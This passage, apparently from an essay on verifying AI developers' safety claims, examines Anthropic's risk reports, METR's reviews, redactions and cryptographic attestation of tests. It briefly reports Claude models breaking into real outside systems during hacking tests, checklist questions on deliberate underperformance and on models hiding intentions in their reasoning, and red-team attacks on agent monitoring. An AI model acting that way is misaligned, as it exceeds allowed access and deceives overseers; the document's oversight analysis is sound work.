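- Do the developer's documents agree with one another?
- Did a claim, a threshold or a rating change between versions?

**Support.** Checking whether a claim points to evidence takes the least time, and it sometimes reveals a gap in the most important statement. On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The declaration gives no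 pointer to evidence. This gap is less worrying than one behind a reassuring claim because a company has less reason to invent such an admission, although investors might welcome a sign of rapid progress.

The space given to each claim is a rough guide to where to look for missing links. In the misalignment section of the August report, Anthropic spends nine pages on Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It spends less than a page each on Claim 6, on limiting the harm from a pervasively misaligned model, and Claim 8, on misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately. A short argument can be sound, particularly if it draws on an earlier one, but these two claims are the ones to check first.

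A reader can also look for subjects that a report makes no claims about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic left hacking out of its report's core dangers, though he understood the argument that hacking alone might not be catastrophic enough.

A reader can check whether the named evidence is relevant, meaning that it would bear on the claim if it were accurate. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace at which models improve, and the company warns in its policy that doubling this pace "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. A claim about pace that links to a staff survey about productivity therefore also needs an argument connecting the two.

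Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supplies one. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic or see the evidence that Anthropic withheld. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
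2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, and the computing power grows no faster than before, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of the work.
3. Researchers would therefore need to get through roughly four to nine times as much work, the squares of two and three.

The same model also implies that doubling researchers' output speeds up progress on algorithms by only about 1.4 times, and overall progress by less. So if staff say that an AI model has doubled their productivity, the implied speedup in progress is well within "less than a factor of 2". Cotra is very uncertain about the figures, and the model behind them is crude, but any reader can run this check.

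Developers sometimes disclose that a test is no longer relevant. As Constantin reported, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its clearest evaluations had saturated, so a link to one of them no longer supports a claim about how a new model compares with the previous one.

A reader can check whether a conclusion is stronger than the claims that support it. Anthropic's Claim 3, that severe, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four smaller claims it rests on. In two of them Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely", and in the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

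This can be valid, because separate pieces of evidence can add up. For example, suppose a reader starts at 50% and takes "unlikely" to mean 15% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 30%. If the four lines of evidence are independent, their odds multiply and the probability falls to about 0.6%, which counts as very unlikely. If all four reflect the same underlying facts, the probability stays at about 15%. The published argument therefore needs to give a reason to think the four are independent. A public reader can check whether it gives one, but would need the evidence to judge whether the reason is true.

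A reader can check whether two documents agree, though documents that seem to conflict may be answering different questions. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing a day later, the company said that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that both can be true because the system card covers one model, while the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. Somebody who read only one of them would have learned only half of the company's position.

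Some conflicts occur within a single document. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic accepts versions of his objections at several points in the August report "but then forgets that it conceded them" and leaves its conclusions unchanged. An outsider can settle this kind of complaint by reading the report, which contains both the concessions and the conclusions.

A reader can learn more by comparing documents by different authors. On 6 November, Cotra compared Anthropic's policy with METR's separate assessment of how fast the company's research was moving, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic made its own declaration four days later. Cotra used only public documents, but she relied on a measurement that METR could make only because it had access, and she was judging Anthropic's position in the autumn rather than in July.

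**Change.** Anthropic has kept old versions of its main documents public, so readers can compare them. The three versions of one paragraph in its prospectus are an instructive case:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" |
| 2 November | It had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
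| 10 November | It had met the threshold; the sentence that no current model exceeded it was gone |

Zinner looked for a separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom and on its policy page and found none. A reader who relied on the policy page, where such a change would seem to belong, would have missed it.

Thresholds can change as well as ratings, so a rating means little without its threshold. Constantin reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August Anthropic wrote that its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic listed the change in the report's opening chapter, but a reader who skipped to the verdict would not have known about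 it.

Contents lists are a poor way to find such edits. The February and July versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.0 and 3.4, have identical headings throughout the chapter on risk reports, so a reader has to compare the text itself. Claim numbers can also change between reports. Claim 1 in the misalignment argument of the February risk report concerned prior expectations, including experience with earlier models. By August that experience had moved to Claim 3.1 and Claim 1 dealt with hidden abilities, so a link to "Claim 1" would now lead to a different argument. A permanent identifier for each claim would prevent this, and so would a dated list of changes like the one Anthropic keeps for its safety roadmap. On 10 July, for example, Anthropic recorded there that it had dropped a 90-day target for updating the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how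 the model should behave, and would instead keep it in step with the version used in training.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, made comparisons of this kind without special access, the day after Anthropic published the 186-page report. Two of the four ratings had worsened, though neither was now above "low". Misalignment had gone from "very low" to "low", and the rating for known chemical and biological weapons had received what the blogger called "a quiet retroactive downgrade". The rating for automated research had not changed, but Anthropic held it "with noticeably less conviction".

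### What these checks miss

The downgrade for known weapons also shows the limit of comparing documents. It followed from the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, which nobody outside the company could have found that way in February because Anthropic had not yet written it down.

Accuracy is out of reach for the same reason. It took METR, with its access, to find the miscounted answer in the staff survey.

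Results that a developer leaves out are even harder to find. In summer 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked which period, models and kinds of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. These questions matter because, without knowing how the runs were chosen, a reader can't tell what share of all test runs Anthropic reviewed. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

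Relevant evidence can be left out unintentionally. Public measurements of AI progress, for example, naturally use public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that anyone who plotted only released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR's data on unreleased models ruled out that argument, so an outsider could have analyzed the released models correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

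### How much a pointer should change a reader's mind

A pointer to evidence that public readers cannot open may still make a claim more credible, depending on how often developers attach pointers to badly supported claims. The figures below are invented.

If a reader is 70% sure that a claim in a safety document is well supported, then about 70 of 100 such claims would be well supported and 30 would not. If developers attach pointers to 90% of the supported claims and 60% of the unsupported ones, 63 supported and 18 unsupported claims would have pointers. A reader who sees a pointer should therefore be 63 ÷ 81 ≈ 78% sure that the claim is well supported.

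If developers instead attach pointers to 90% of unsupported claims, the same rate as for supported ones, 27 unsupported claims have pointers rather than 18. Of the 90 claims with pointers, 63 (70%) are supported. That is the same share as among all claims, so a pointer doesn't help the reader tell which claims are supported.

Finally, suppose someone with access opens a random sample of pointers and publishes the failures. Developers become more careful, and only 20% of unsupported claims, or 6, still carry a pointer. Of the 69 claims with pointers, 63 are now supported, so the reader's confidence in such a claim rises to about 91%.

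The same figures also show what to make of a claim with no pointer.

| Unsupported claims that carry a pointer | Confidence if there is a pointer | Confidence if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 37% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 91% | 23% |

In the top row, a pointer raises confidence by 8 points, and a missing pointer lowers it by 33. The drop is larger because most claims have pointers. A public reader with only an hour would do better to list the claims without pointers than to study the ones with them.

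The first column is the weak part of the calculation, because a public reader can't measure how often developers attach pointers to unsupported claims. A reader who guesses 60% when the true rate is 90% ends up with 8 points of unjustified confidence. Spot checks deter bad pointers and also provide data on how common they are. If a reviewer opened 20 pointers chosen at random and all 20 led to adequate evidence, the share of bad ones would probably be below about 14%, and the reader could use that figure instead of a guess.

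A claim can also count as "well supported" when there is real doubt about whether it is true, as the August report shows. The claim that the speed-up was less than a factor of 2 would count as supported in this calculation because the central estimate was below 2. A reader could be 91% sure of this, and be right, without suspecting that Anthropic thought a factor above 2 was plausible.

### Assertion or commitment

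Sceptics hold that a pointer to hidden evidence is only another assertion, because the people who wrote the claim also wrote the pointer, chose the evidence and decided to withhold it. They argue that "We have strong evidence, see redacted appendix" gives the reader no more information than "We have strong evidence", and is more dangerous because it looks more rigorous. Bringing in a reviewer does not fully answer the objection. METR kept control of its own conclusions, but Anthropic could still redact what METR published. On this view, every reader belongs in the middle row of the table, and a developer that adds more links to redacted material only makes its document look better than it is.

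The opposing view starts from the fact that secrets in large companies do not always keep. "We are confident that the risk is low" can never be proved false. By contrast, a single log file could refute the evidence record for M's 8 long exercises, which names a build, a date and a result. A developer that writes such a record is giving a hostage to everyone who may one day see the log:

- Regulators may ask for it. California's SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
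- Courts can order a company to hand over documents, and shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus.
- Staff may object. Anthropic let its technical employees read the redacted parts of its 2025 pilot report, so many people were in a position to notice a pointer that led nowhere.
- Documents leak, as Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill did in 2026.

The risk of exposure can deter false pointers even when exposure is unlikely. If a developer gains one unit of benefit from a false pointer and would lose twenty if caught, it expects to lose on average once the chance of being caught passes 5%. A developer that expects to publish a new report every few months for many years has many occasions to be caught.

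Recent events give the second view some support. Anthropic's statements on acceleration became franker from one filing to the next in the document where false statements carry the clearest legal penalties. The penalties may not be the reason, because METR also published its findings five days before the last amendment and the company's own data were changing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a second case, in which the company told Congress in a letter that the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later backed away from this claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. The claim was specific enough to retract, unlike a statement that the company took the incidents seriously.

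But a commitment gives outsiders grounds to ask a question without the power to compel an answer. Casar's office could ask about the 141,006 runs because Anthropic had published the number. It asked in a follow-up letter because it considered the company's reply of 24 August incomplete. Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows about AI-driven research, which would compel an answer. Without a subpoena or something like it, the threat of exposure depends on luck or on the company's willingness to let people in.

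Delay also weakens the deterrent. METR's review appeared twelve weeks after the August report, which is quick by the standards of courts and regulators. Anthropic's research continued during those weeks, and five days after the review the company declared the threshold met. If the exposure had taken two years, it would have concerned models that nobody used any more.

The greatest weakness of the commitment argument is that the threat of exposure deters only false statements, and the August statement was not false. A regulator, judge or whistleblower who opened the private report would have found a central estimate below 2, as Anthropic had told the public. METR objected because it asked whether the wording informed readers, which is a stricter test. A developer can avoid being contradicted by being vague, and fear of exposure may even encourage this.

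A pointer to hidden evidence is useful in proportion to what it rules out. "See redacted appendix" rules out almost nothing. Anthropic could have withheld every model name and measurement and still have written that its central estimate on 15 July was below 2 by less than 0.1, and that it thought a higher figure plausible. If METR had then opened the private report and found a central estimate of 1.6 or 2.3, it could have reported that Anthropic's statement was wrong.

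## Relying on a reviewer who has seen the evidence

METR could judge the phrase "less than a factor of 2" because Anthropic had let it read the private version of the August report. An external reviewer with this access follows links to evidence that public readers cannot see and tells them what it found. How much this helps the public depends on what the developer lets the reviewer see and publish, and those terms have been very different across METR's reviews of Anthropic.

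### What a reviewer can vouch for

Suppose M's developer publishes its claim about company networks but withholds the transcripts of the 8 long exercises, because they contain working attack methods. A reviewer who reads the transcripts could publish any of these statements:

- The developer gave us 160 transcripts from the third build, and M completed none of the exercises.
- The exercises were about as hard as breaking into a well-defended company network.
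- We agree that the risk is low.

A public reader who believes the statement about the 160 transcripts can do the rest of the reasoning alone, and might notice that the public received the fifth build. Another expert who read the same transcripts might disagree about whether the exercises were hard enough. A reviewer who writes "We agree that the risk is low" is drawing on everything it knows, including things it learned elsewhere. METR agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 in May mostly because of outside evidence. Somebody who knew only that METR agreed could easily have assumed that the evidence in Anthropic's report was sound.

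To rely on even the plainest statement from a reviewer, the public has to believe that the reviewer is honest, that it read the transcripts competently and that the developer handed over all of them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists should only have to trust that evaluators are not lying, and that on hard scientific questions these scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own views.

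Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, accepts that evaluators cannot fully achieve this. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it described its methods but did not share its prompts or code. She also sees openness as a check on evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only an overall verdict, outsiders cannot tell whether it investigated well, and a company can more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

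### The assurance checklist

In the October 2025 review, METR tried to make it harder for Anthropic to leave something out by using an assurance checklist. The checklist contained ten assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR published the assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

One assumption about the model was that Anthropic had not trained it in a way that would silently reduce an ability covered by the company's thresholds for autonomy and AI research. Another was that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform at any point in training. The most useful was a general one, that Anthropic had shared everything its researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. If a developer confirms that assumption, leaving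 out an essential fact makes its answer false, whereas without the question it could omit the fact and still say nothing untrue.

The checklist also led to a correction that a public reader could not have prompted. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone reading that reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

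METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so it could compare their accounts. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview is a weak check. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of the staff METR might interview would know that an answer was wrong and would say so. One interview would miss the problem 70% of the time, five would miss it 17% of the time, and ten 3%. If the share were 5%, ten interviews would still miss it 60% of the time. These figures hold only if METR picks people at random, since volunteers may be unusually loyal or unusually worried.

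METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's answers, including its estimates of effective compute, a measure of how much computation a model would have needed to reach its performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR considered these estimates important for judging what Opus 4 could do. On this point, the public was relying on Anthropic's unverified estimates as well as on METR's account of them.

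### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the redactions in the pilot report. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions using four tests:

- Scope: what kind of information did the developer remove, and how much?
- Justification: does the reviewer accept the reasons the developer has given in public?
- Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
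- Materiality: does any redaction bear on a point where the reviewer substantially disagrees with the report?

The materiality test covers only redactions that bear on a disagreement, so a redaction can pass even if it hides the only evidence for a claim that the reviewer accepts. METR went further than its own wording and identified the only redactions that mattered to its assessment of the claims, which were the compute estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. After METR recommended a summary, Anthropic stated in the public report that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute. Readers still did not have the number, but they knew that an outsider had seen it.

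Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred in the text, and METR confirmed that the marks were accurate. Unlike a general notice that "some information has been removed", this lets a reader following links see which claims have lost some of their support, and gives them an outsider's word that nothing is missing from the unmarked passages.

Marks and tests apply only to information that the developer originally put in the report. In its updated May 2026 review, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

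A developer could therefore pass all four tests by keeping its sensitive evidence out of both versions. A reviewer could close this gap by asking for a list of everything the developer relied on but left out, and applying the four tests to that list.

### The terms of four reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Sixteen days later, METR published a much larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, together with the review of the August report's section on automated research. The table compares these with the two earlier reviews.

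| Review | Evidence seen | Time | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | Redactions in METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal staff review, sample test data, checklist answers, talks with staff | 20 August to 28 October | Review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | None |
| METR, May 2026 | Additional non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | Published 8 May, on a February report | None mentioned in METR's summary | None mentioned in METR's summary |
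| Jurkovic and colleagues, 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the August report only | "Relatively lightweight" | Veto publication or redact any part | None |
| METR, 5 November 2026 | Private report, internal data on models and training, about 15 staff interviews | 12 August to 29 October, about 2.5 full-time staff | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

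METR has done other reviews of the company. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic shared the unredacted version of a report on Opus 4.6.

The heaviest redactions came in the project where METR had the widest access, which makes sense because a reviewer who has seen more secrets has more to remove before publication. An unredacted review is therefore not in itself a sign of openness. Jurkovic and colleagues had read a single document, and their conclusions may not have required many confidential details.

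A right to veto is more worrying than a right to redact, because the public may never learn that a vetoed review existed. If six of ten reviews are favourable and the developer vetoes two of the four critical ones, the public sees six favourable reviews out of eight, or 75% instead of 60%. The public can still see a redacted review, and under the November terms METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

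Anthropic's checks before publication don't seem to have weakened either review. METR understood the 2025 check as a way to prevent leaks, and Anthropic made no changes. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions. They also expected different terms for METR's future work with the company.

Drafts can also change for good reasons. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, and METR had added some new ones. These changes improved the public report, but readers could not see how weak Anthropic's first attempt had been. METR solved this in May 2026 by publishing its original review alongside the updated one.

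### What Anthropic removed in November

For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, data on several stages of training, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa, METR found the access better than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models,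 which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is about as wide as the published benchmark analysis gave, so the hidden evidence does not seem to have settled how large the speed-up was. It mattered more for other questions, such as what was causing the speed-up and whether it could continue.

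| Finding | What the public can see | What the public takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The benchmark analysis and its range | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, and the other evidence behind METR's overall view |
| AI causes about 80% of the speed-up | METR's account of interviews and informal staff polls | Some of the evidence that METR used to weigh rival explanations |
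| METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of the bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and productivity is not the same as the pace of progress.

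METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, either in the table or in the text. However, it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers of a vague description know that something is missing but may not be able to judge how much it matters.

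In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic repeats the reasons it gave in the pilot report for withholding details, which are misuse and commercial sensitivity. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brinsa quotes an Associated Press report on a post by Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy. McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to speed up.

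This argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because if the danger is that AI research accelerates too fast, publishing a working method for accelerating it could increase that danger. But almost any detailed evidence about acceleration might help a rival a little, so the argument could also justify hiding evidence that was merely embarrassing. METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

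Readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. If METR were reporting only that a log file showed no successful attacks, readers would need to trust little more than its honesty. With ambiguous evidence, a completely honest reviewer can still reach the wrong conclusion, and nobody outside can catch the error. Cotra's standard therefore fails in the cases where outsiders could contribute most.

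Readers can learn a little from how the evidence changed the reviewers' minds. Mowshowitz points out that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The team nevertheless concluded that the speed-up was about two times, which suggests that the evidence was persuasive. Reviewers could make this comparison easier by publishing their predictions before they see the evidence.

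### Could a developer game the review?

METR acknowledged after the 2025 pilot that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. In the pilot, METR relied on Anthropic to answer the checklist truthfully, find volunteers for the interviews and supply compute estimates that METR could not verify. A dishonest developer could have exploited this reliance just by sharing a misleading selection of genuine documents.

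Anthropic gave a partial answer on 15 October 2026, when it said it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff can use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. They have company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

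The main advantage of this access is that a reviewer no longer needs to know what to ask for. Someone who can search internal systems may find a discarded test or a message raising concerns that a developer would never have shared with reviewers. If the company then refuses a request, the reviewer at least knows there is something it has not seen.

The November assessment took about 2.5 full-time staff just over eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. That is a lot for an outside review, but very little for understanding a large company's entire research programme. Six people working inside the company will understand it much better, though they may also start to see problems the way their hosts do.

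Reviewers can also reduce their dependence on the developer's records by producing their own results. METR's *Updates* lists two projects of this kind. In the first, published in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI for a report in October. A developer has much less control over the results of such attacks than over how it describes its monitoring system on paper.

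Wider access also creates a security problem. In August 2026 METR disclosed that earlier that year attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and had later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believed that the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. Still, a small non-profit that holds secrets from several AI companies is an obvious target, and a developer can reasonably worry about giving it copies of its evidence. Having reviewers work on company hardware helps, because the evidence can stay on the developer's systems.

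### Who pays the reviewer, and who chooses it

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise in testing frontier models and independence from the company they assess. Evaluators should not own shares in that company or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR's finances fit this fairly well. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office and receives support from AISI. It accepts substantial amounts of free model use from the companies, but in the November assessment it used the free access from Anthropic mostly for data analysis. Its August funding update reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it does not appear to need any company's money.

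METR does need a developer's invitation to review private evidence, and a reviewer who expects to ask for access again next year has a reason to avoid offending the developer this year. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could continue these reviews if it fell out with one of them, but not if it fell out with all of them.

So far there is little sign that METR softens its conclusions out of politeness. It published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports in both May and November, and Anthropic widened METR's access after the May review. This is good evidence about these two organisations, but it does not show that another developer would respond to criticism the same way, or that Anthropic would if a review threatened a product launch.

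The developer's power to choose its reviewers is harder to remove. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Having several reviewers lets them check one another's work and makes the company less reliant on METR, but it also lets a less scrupulous company choose whichever reviewer is most agreeable on a difficult question. A developer could address this by announcing each reviewer and the section it will cover before the work starts, so that outsiders would notice if a review failed to appear.

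### Checking claims or looking for new evidence

Cotra has a more basic objection to asking reviewers to verify safety claims. She thinks most of the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders investigate those questions directly, by forming hypotheses and gathering evidence as scientists do.

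In its 5 November review of the August report, METR started from Anthropic's statement about its position in July and concluded that the company might have crossed its threshold. In its acceleration assessment of the same date, METR started from its own question, how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and gave an estimate with a range, a likely cause and a list of doubts. The public learned more from the assessment, and Cotra could use it to reach her own verdict on the threshold.

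But open-ended investigations take a lot of work, and they do not replace checking claims. If nobody compares a company's statements with its private evidence, the company can keep publishing misleading ones while the investigators study something else. More precise claims would make this checking faster. A reviewer could confirm in minutes that a central estimate is within 0.1 of a threshold, but might need weeks to decide whether a risk is "very low".

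For M, a useful statement from the reviewer would be narrow and would cover the terms of the review. All details here are invented.

| Entry | Reviewer's statement |
|---|---|
| Link checked | From the claim about company networks to the record of 4 March |
| Evidence opened | All 160 transcripts and the script that ran the test |
| Requested but refused | Transcripts of practice runs in February |
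| Finding | No attempt completed an exercise; a software fault ended two attempts early |
| Judgement | The exercises resemble a real attack, but two of the eight are too easy to tell us much |
| Developer's rights | May redact attack details; may not veto publication |
| Redactions | One, the name of a tool; it does not affect the finding |
| Not checked | Whether the transcripts came from the third build |

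The refused practice runs would be the obvious thing for a regulator or journalist to ask about. The build is a different problem, because a reviewer who reads the transcripts months later cannot tell from the text alone which version of M produced them. If the developer has kept the third build, the reviewer could ask to rerun some of the exercises, but similar results would not rule out a different build. Otherwise, the reviewer and everyone who relies on the review have to accept the developer's labels.

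## Technical proof that withheld tests were run as described

Cryptography can let any reader check some claims that would otherwise rest on trust in a developer's labels. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, writes that outsiders can't confirm that the system a lab tested is the one they are using, or that a transcript is complete. She compares AI models with commercial operating systems, whose makers now normally give every component a fingerprint. Frontier models have no equivalent, so the name "Model 4.5" could refer to a different model tomorrow.

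Tang's plan has three steps:

1. The developer publishes an identity hash, a kind of fingerprint, with each version of the model that it deploys.
2. It runs the tests for its system card in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip, and keeps complete transcripts.
3. It puts a copy of the deployed model in escrow, so that somebody holds the copy and releases it on a schedule fixed in advance.

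Before the release, Tang suggests, zero-knowledge proofs can show that the model with that hash gave particular outputs.

### Fingerprints for the model and the test

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash.

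M's developer could therefore publish the hash of the third build with its test results and the hash of the fifth build on release. The hashes would differ, so any reader could see that the developer had tested one build and released another.

The developer can hash the 8 long exercises too, so that nobody can swap in easier ones later undetected. Hashing does not hide a predictable file. An outsider who suspects that the developer used a particular public exercise could hash that exercise and compare the two hashes. Developers prevent this by adding a long random value, called a salt, to the file before they hash it, and they can give the salt to a reviewer later.

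A model's hash can also change when its behavior barely does. If the developer stores each of M's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in 4 bits instead of 16 to save money, M may behave almost identically but will have a new hash. The developer then has to argue that the two versions are alike, just as it would to apply M's March results to the fifth build.

The hardest step is matching the hash to the deployed model. Customers of an online service send and receive text, but they cannot hash a file on the developer's computers. Without further evidence, they have to trust that the hash in the model's name matches the model they are using.

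Tang wants people to be able to replay the model's answers under deterministic inference. Inference, or running a trained model, can produce different answers to the same prompt. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that the rounding of decimal numbers depends on the software routine, how many requests the machine processes together and the order in which it adds numbers. A rounding difference can change one word, which then affects every word after it. Deterministic inference removes this variation, so anyone with the model, prompt and settings can reproduce an answer. But the public doesn't have the model until it leaves escrow.

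### Running the test on a chip that signs the result

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, keeps a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine. Even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change them while the program runs. M's developer could use one as follows:

1. Before the test, it publishes the hashes of the third build, the 8 exercises and the code that runs and marks them.
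2. It loads all three into the enclave, and the chip records hashes of its own firmware and of the software it has started.
3. M attempts the exercises, and the software hashes the transcripts and the scores.
4. The chip signs all these hashes with a secret key that nobody can extract from it. The signed statement is the attestation.
5. A reader checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, then compares the hashes with the published ones and with the hash of the deployed model.

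The reader learns that the third build completed none of the exercises, but never sees the exercises themselves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this method to safety benchmarks. Many earlier uses of enclaves mainly kept data secret, but this research also uses them to show that nobody interfered with the computation.

An attestation identifies the marking code but does not show that the code is fair. A chip would sign the output of a program that printed "0 of 160" regardless of what M did. The developer therefore has to publish the code or let a human reviewer read it.

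Attestation also requires readers to trust the chip. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that it moves trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. It also works only on certain GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), and Song notes that it does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways. *Attestable Audits* includes the enclave's software in the signed measurements so that verifiers can stop accepting a version found to have a flaw, which means that an old attestation may need checking again. A developer that keeps the machine in its own building is also unusually well placed to attack it, so a neutral data centre would be safer.

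### A test that neither side could see

Google DeepMind and several partners announced a working version of this approach in August 2026. One partner was AVERI, a non-profit think tank that, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*, wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal".

The partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the submission, approval and running of each side's code.

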